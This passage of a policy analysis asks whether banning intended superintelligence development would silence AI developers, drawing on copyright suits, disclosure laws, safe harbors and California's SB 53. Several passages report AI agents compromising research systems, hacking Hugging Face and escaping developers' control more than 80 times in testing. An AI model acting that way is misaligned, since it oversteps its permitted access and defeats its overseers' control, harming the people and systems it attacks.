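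Chinese technology companies have been through a longer silence of this kind. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech, and the authorities halted the share offering of its affiliate Ant. Afra writes that large companies then stopped describing grand visions of the future, and that many founders feared saying the wrong thing in public. Wu's speech in 2025, almost five years later, was a notable break with that habit. Ma had provoked the government directly, and the authorities went on to punish several other industries, so the case is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a narrow law. But it does suggest that silence can spread well beyond the person punished and last for years.

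### Training data before and after the copyright suits

The closest precedent within AI is the disclosure of training data. A list of the text and images a company used to train its models can help authors prove that the company copied their work, even though copyright law doesn't forbid the company from naming its sources. Under an intent-based ban, developers' stated aims would similarly serve as evidence against them.

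Developers used to say more about their training data. In 2020 OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 listed five sources of training text and their sizes, though it identified two collections of books only as "Books1" and "Books2". In February 2023 Meta's paper on its first LLaMA model was more specific and named Books3, a collection that contained pirated books. That July the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors sued Meta. *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023) notes that the early suits were against companies that had acknowledged training on copyrighted material. Less than two weeks after Silverman sued, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources.

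Meta's change fits the critics' prediction well, but the timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused it. Meta must have written most of the Llama 2 paper before Silverman sued. OpenAI had already withheld details of GPT-4's training data in its March 2023 report, citing competition and safety. At that point, programmers had sued OpenAI over code, but authors had not yet sued it over books. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) concluded only that fear of legal risk, especially over copyright, "may" discourage developers from disclosing their data.

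The transparency index can't establish whether the lawsuits made companies more secretive, because its first edition appeared in October 2023, after the suits had begun. Its average score rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. If lawsuits had made companies secretive about everything, it would be hard to explain why the score rose while more authors and publishers were suing. In 2024 companies gave the researchers new information about computing power, human labor and the rules for users, but they remained vague about where their data came from. This suggests that legal risk may discourage disclosure about the disputed subject without making companies more secretive in general.

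The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers had replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others, so a company could publish the same information and receive a lower score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. But some of the fall reflected less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although no copyright owner could have used those figures to prove infringement. The campaign for a ban that began with the *Statement* in October 2025 can't have caused the decline, because the researchers had already settled all the scores.

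Silence has somewhat helped copyright defendants in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) argues that in the Silverman case, Meta's secrecy about its data and its objections to the size of the search for evidence limited the record on which the case was decided. In the *New York Times* suit, OpenAI also withheld the composition of its training data, citing commercial reasons. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching the data in a controlled environment before OpenAI's engineers erased the results from one of the machines. The plaintiffs did not think this was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names that showed where articles had appeared. Almost a year into the case, the plaintiffs also learned that OpenAI had not been preserving records of ChatGPT's output.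 In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to keep them all, including conversations users had deleted, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

But developers that kept quiet about their training data did not always avoid legal consequences. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a suit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the downloads came to light through the lawsuit, not Anthropic's publications. A German court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the evidence came from prompting the system, so the plaintiff did not need OpenAI to disclose its data.

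Ordinary authors can rarely do what the German plaintiff did. The same paper describes a survey for the British government in which 22% of artists said that developers had used their work to train AI, and 63% did not know. Many of those artists could have checked if the companies had kept publishing lists as specific as Meta's first one. The loss of information is considerable, though nobody can say how much of it the lawsuits caused.

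### Secrecy that has little to do with liability

Competition gives developers a strong reason to keep quiet even about lawful work. When California began to require summaries of training data, xAI sued, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would help its competitors, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). A company could use the same argument to protect itself from authors' copyright claims, so the stated reason may not be the only one. Differences between business models suggest that customers also strongly influence what companies disclose. On the index's questions about data, labor and computing power, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points as the rest. Business customers can ask for such information before they sign a contract, which most users of free chatbots can't do.

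Scores on the index ranged from 14 to 95, and Wan and colleagues concluded that the differences mostly reflected how much each company prioritized transparency, rather than pressures shared across the industry.

Security is another reason to withhold information. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI promised to keep reporting its progress toward recursive self-improvement, balanced against the need to protect security and proprietary information. It will presumably withhold some results even without a ban, and anyone who later measures a ban's effect on candor will have to account for that.

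### What outsiders would lose

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how their models performed on internal tests, but that much of this remains undisclosed. If developers stopped talking, outsiders would lose the partial information they now have, which is hard to replace.

In its September 2026 post, for example, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. It also reported that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI called its measurements preliminary. But nobody outside the company could have produced them, and they let readers judge whether the "research intern"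 deserved its name.

According to the post, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research systems in July. In August it restricted Astra, its most advanced model, to more secure systems, and the computing power devoted to experiments with that class of model fell by 59% in a week. But other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so the total amount of this work hardly changed.

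Supporters of a ban could quote OpenAI's post as evidence that a company's promise to pause achieves little, while opponents could use it to show that companies do act on their promises. Legislators designing a pause need the information either way, because a rule that restricts only the newest model may move the work to an older one. Under a recklessness test, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against publishing the post, since it records a serious incident followed by more training.

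Dated goals are valuable for a similar reason. OpenAI announced in 2025 when it expected to have an AI research intern, so people could compare its progress with the forecast a year later. If OpenAI keeps to its schedule, governments have until March 2028 to prepare for the automated researcher. Zuckerberg's essay promising personal superintelligence is much less useful to them, because it sets neither a firm date nor a test for when Meta has succeeded. If a ban led both companies to fall silent, losing OpenAI's schedule would matter considerably more than losing Zuckerberg's promise.

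If developers stopped describing their work, outsiders could still test released models, as the plaintiff in the German copyright case did, and satellite images and electricity records would still show that companies were building enormous data centers. But outsiders can't prompt a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, and a data center looks much the same whether its owner is running office assistants or automating AI research. Outsiders would therefore find it hardest to follow the work that most worries supporters of a ban.

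## Whether protecting or requiring disclosure restores candor

Legislators who want an intent-based ban without losing this information could promise not to use certain disclosures against developers. They could also order developers to disclose what they are doing and punish those that refuse. Governments have tried both approaches in other fields, with some success. But most schemes that protect disclosure deal with mistakes and uncertain forecasts, whereas a developer's aim is deliberate.

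### Safe harbors for forecasts

A safe harbor shields specified statements or reports from liability. In 1995 the US Congress created one for companies' forecasts because it believed that fear of shareholder suits was stopping managers from discussing the future. As de la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin explain, a company must identify which statements are forward-looking and warn clearly that events may turn out differently. If it does, shareholders generally can't win a suit over a forecast that proves wrong.

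Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies. After the law passed, more of them issued forecasts of earnings and sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a greater risk of lawsuits, which suggests that the technology boom of the late 1990s was not the only cause. Forecast errors did not change significantly, so managers were apparently no more careless in their forecasts than before.

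The same law made shareholder suits harder to bring in other ways, so the safe harbor may account for only part of the effect. The safe harbor also didn't protect companies completely, since those that shareholders sued after 1995 still became less forthcoming. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007) found that companies added cautionary language when their risk of a lawsuit rose but did not remove it when the risk fell. If AI developers behaved the same way, a legislature would do better to protect their statements from the first day of a ban than to add protection after they had started saying less.

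The American safe harbor already covers management's "plans and objectives", so a listed company that announces a plan to build superintelligence has some protection against shareholder suits if the plan fails. That protection would not help under an intent-based ban, because it covers claims that a statement was false, and a prosecutor would argue that the developer meant what it said. The warnings that satisfy securities law could even help the prosecutor, since a company that cautions investors that its technology might escape human control has recorded that it knew of the risk.

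A legislature would have to bar courts from using developers' stated aims as evidence of the offense to make it safe to state them. Developers could then speak freely, but the ban would lose the extra deterrence that came from using their statements, as it did in the payoff model when courts ignored what developers said.

Alberta has tried a broader form of protection. *Recent Legislative Developments Relating To Greenwashing And Environmental Claims In Canada* (2025), from the law firm Dentons, describes a December 2025 law that lets the province make regulations shielding companies from liability for what they disclose, or leave out, while trying to comply with its securities rules. The law specifically mentions climate disclosures, which many Canadian companies had cut back after Bill C-59. It protects no one until the province makes those regulations, and Dentons expected any regulations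 to protect companies better against regulators than against private lawsuits.

Protecting omissions as well as statements is a strange way to encourage candor, since a company can use the same protection to say less. Alberta's law is also limited by jurisdiction, because a province can't normally override federal law. Similarly, a British promise not to use a developer's statements would not bind a prosecutor in California, so a company with offices in both places would have to consider the stricter jurisdiction before it spoke.

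### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Since 1975, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems, including their own violations, to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and shares the lessons with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. In its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to use a report, or any information derived from it, to punish anyone. It may still act on violations it learns about elsewhere, but it will waive a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation within ten days and had no violation on record in the previous five years.

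The scheme has received more than 2.3 million reports, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*, and over 10,000 now arrive in a typical month. AOPA's *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, written by a lawyer for a pilots' association, recommends the program because a waiver can keep a pilot flying. After *Grokster*, lawyers gave file-sharing companies the opposite advice, telling them to be careful what they put in writing. The number of reports shows that people will describe their own mistakes to a government agency if they trust it not to punish them, though it doesn't show how many accidents the program has prevented.

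That trust depends on limits that would exclude the main offense under an intent-based ban. The FAA waives penalties only for violations that were "inadvertent and not deliberate", and NASA forwards reports of crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. Under the same rules, a developer that reported its own pursuit of superintelligence would get no waiver, because the crime was deliberate, and prosecutors would receive the report with the company's name on it.

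Aviation's reporting system would work better for safety incidents, which are the focus of the British bill's self-reporting clause. An engineer could report that a model had escaped from its test environment without having to say what the company hoped to build. But anonymity would be harder to maintain than in aviation, where thousands of pilots might have misheard an instruction from a control tower. Only a few companies could have lost control of a model during one of the world's largest training runs, so readers could often guess who had written a report. Developers would therefore have to rely on the legal bar against using their reports.

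### Polluters and doctors

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a related bargain since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the part of the fine based on how serious the violation was. The agency also generally won't recommend prosecuting the company. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law, and it excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

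Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in a 2008 paper that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they received immunity for what they reported. In a 2011 paper, they found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in a 2004 study, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, that most of the reported violations were minor, such as paperwork failures. If AI developers followed this pattern, they would report late test results and keep quiet about a forbidden project. They might report little at all unless inspectors visited often enough to make discovery likely.

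Correcting a violation would also be much more disruptive under a ban. A factory can fix a leaking valve and keep operating, but a developer that admitted to pursuing superintelligence would have to abandon its main project. A lighter penalty would persuade developers already thinking of stopping to disclose, but not those determined to continue.

Medical apology laws come closer to what a developer would need, because they keep a person's own words out of court. More than 30 American states have passed them so that doctors can express regret without helping a patient sue. Most of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", so a patient's lawyer may still quote a surgeon's admission of fault, such as "I cut the wrong artery."

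Studies of these laws conflict. In 2011 Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that they led to faster settlements and reduced payments in the most severe cases by tens of thousands of dollars. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi studied a national insurer's records for a single medical specialty and found that the laws increased the chance of a lawsuit against doctors who did not regularly perform surgery but made little difference for surgeons. One possible reason for the increase is that patients learn from an apology that something went wrong, and although they can't quote it to a jury, they can hire a lawyer and look for other evidence.

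A developer would face the same problem if a law excluded its stated aims from trial but let investigators read them, since an interview about superintelligence could still prompt an inspection. The two studies show that keeping a statement out of court doesn't reliably reduce the legal risk of making it. They don't show whether the laws made doctors more candid, because neither counted how often doctors apologized.

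### When governments require companies to report

Compulsory disclosure can reduce the penalty on candor even if developers' statements can still be used against them. If quiet developers must reveal the same facts as outspoken ones, they lose much of their advantage, as they did in the payoff model when investigators got better at proving a developer's aim from its conduct. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right to withhold records on the ground that the records are incriminating, so Congress could require such disclosure without offering immunity in return.

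The largest recent study of such rules suggests that they help outsiders catch misleading claims. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,939 companies in 53 countries from 2007 to 2021. In 27 of those countries, governments or stock exchanges began requiring companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. The study's database shows that, in an average year, the media, campaigners or other outsiders accused 3.9% of companies of misleading the public. The reporting requirements raised a company's chance of being accused by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with companies in countries without them.

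If the requirements had simply made companies more honest, accusations should have fallen. Akyildirim and colleagues think accusations rose because outsiders could compare a company's advertising with its compulsory report, which made them better at catching misleading claims. They consider this more likely than companies misleading the public more. The increase was concentrated among large companies and those that financial analysts followed, and it was greater in countries with freer expression and more effective governments. This pattern suggests better detection, because companies that wanted to lie more would have had a better chance of getting away with it where fewer people were watching.

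This argument is plausible but not conclusive. Large companies face the most pressure to look virtuous, so they may have exaggerated more as well as being caught more often. Accusations can also be wrong. But the increase also appeared among companies that had voluntarily published sustainability reports before the rules, so it is harder to attribute to companies new to reporting. The effect was clear for government rules but not for stock exchange rules.

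The effect of compulsory disclosure for AI would depend heavily on what developers had to report. A statement of purpose would only give readers another claim to test, unlike an emissions figure, which helps them test claims about climate change. Figures on training tasks and automated experiments would make relabeling harder, because they might contradict the developer's label.

### California's SB 53

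California already requires some AI developers to disclose safety information. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The act applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the evaluation group METR. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

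Large developers must publish their safety plans. All covered developers must publish reports on new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months (Wilson Sonsini, 2025). Outsiders find these models the hardest to observe. But the public won't see the summaries, because the legislature made them confidential when it narrowed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. From 2027 the public will receive only anonymous, combined information about incidents (McGuireWoods, 2025).

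SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't require a company to say whether it is trying to build superintelligence. Its penalties would also be far too small to outweigh what a developer would gain from silence under a serious ban. The legislature cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In the payoff model, silence saved a developer £600 million, before subtracting the value of the lost publicity.

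The whistleblower rules may be more useful. Employers can't use contracts to stop covered employees from telling the authorities about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and they can't punish employees for doing so. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and a court can order the employer to pay their legal costs. Under an intent-based ban, such employees could reveal what a company was trying to build even if its executives never said so in public. The risk of exposure would also give the company less reason to stay silent.

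But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature removed contractors from its protection. A research manager who knows the company's goal might not qualify. Under a criminal ban, employees who know enough to expose the offense may also have taken part in it, a problem California did not have to solve. They would need immunity from prosecution as well as protection from dismissal, so the gap in the British bill's whistleblowing clause matters.

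### The first disputes in California

California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a compulsory report. Before passing the law, the legislature had limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused harm. The law therefore did not require a report of the kind of near miss that pilots regularly report to NASA. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

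Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated anyway, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November under unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". As evidence, it cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade and quotes current and former employees who feared a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It also includes OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

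No court has yet decided whether any of this makes OpenAI liable, but the complaint is the closest existing example of how a recklessness test could penalize warnings. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that public warnings and answers to an investigator may help the state to sue. But the lawyer would also see risk in false reassurance and silence, since the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Even with subpoena power, a government may wait months for useful documents.

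### How immunity weakens the prosecution's case

A legislature that wants both candor and convictions has to decide which disclosures prosecutors may use. In the example of the two London labs, these are the open lab's strategy memo and its March safety report. Protecting both documents would let the lab be as candid as it liked, but prosecutors would have to prove its aim from its conduct. If the law protected only accident reports, prosecutors could still use the memo against the lab.

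Broad immunity can also prevent prosecutors from using evidence they find elsewhere. In 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran after receiving immunity for his testimony. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at the trial, and prosecutors dropped the case. If a ban protected everything derived from a safety report, as the aviation rules do, a guilty developer could report its whole program early and then argue that all later evidence came from the report.

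A legislature could try to protect warnings without protecting statements of goals. The law could bar prosecutors from using a safety report to prove that a developer knew of a risk or disregarded it, but let them use any document to prove a project's purpose. Prosecutors could no longer use the March report to help convict the open lab of recklessness, but they could still use the strategy memo to help prove that the lab was trying to build superintelligence. Engineers could warn their managers more freely, although executives would still have good reason not to write down their goals.

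Even this limited protection has a drawback, because the threat of prosecution gives executives a reason to take warnings seriously. Suppose 100 projects are heading toward superintelligence. Without protection, engineers write warnings about 30 of them, and executives stop half of those 30. With full protection, engineers write warnings about 80, but executives have less to fear from ignoring them and stop only a quarter of the 80. Suppose also that prosecutors convict 60% of developers that continue after a warning that can be used in court, and 20% of the other developers that continue.

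| Rule for written warnings | Warnings | Projects stopped | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30 | 15 | 23 |
| Full protection | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Protection for engineers always, and for the company only if it stops | 60 | 30 | 26 |

The last rule follows the EPA's approach of rewarding companies only if they correct the violation. It looks best in the table because the table assumes that protecting engineers would double the number of warnings, and that executives would still stop half the projects they were warned about. Companies might instead discourage warnings because they could still be liable for ignoring them. If engineers wrote only 30 warnings, this rule would do no better than no protection. The result therefore depends on whether engineers write warnings to protect themselves or keep quiet to protect their employers, which can't be determined from these invented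 numbers.

Separating warnings from goals is also difficult because a good warning often explains the goal. An engineer might write, "We are training this model to design its successors until they reach superintelligence, so we may soon be unable to check its work." Under the rule above, prosecutors could use the first half to prove the project's purpose. The company's lawyers would tell the engineer to delete that half, and the regulator would receive a vaguer warning.

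If the legislature responded by protecting the whole report, the company could use it to hide its aim from prosecutors. Executives could move the strategy memo into the opening chapter of a "risk assessment", send it to every researcher as a safety briefing and stop producing ordinary plans. The staff would still know what they were working toward, so the company would keep much of the benefit of stating its aim, but prosecutors would lose their best evidence of it. Google's staff had a similar incentive to bring lawyers into sensitive discussions.

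Courts could limit this abuse by protecting only documents whose main purpose was safety, and only the copy sent to the regulator. English judges already apply a dominant-purpose test when companies claim that documents prepared for a lawsuit are confidential. But a judge might need to read the whole report to decide, and an honest safety team wouldn't know in advance whether its work qualified. The legislature could also require executives to sign a separate statement of the project's objectives, with no immunity. Executives who lied would face another charge, but its penalty, like the British draft's penalty for concealment, might be too light to matter beside the penalty for the main offense.

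An amnesty might work better for aims that developers have already stated. Before a ban took effect, the government could promise not to use old interviews, plans and fundraising documents against any developer that handed over its records and ended the prohibited work. What outspoken developers said when the work was legal would no longer put them at a disadvantage to newcomers, and officials would learn how far the research had gone. A developer that intended to continue in secret would have no reason to accept.
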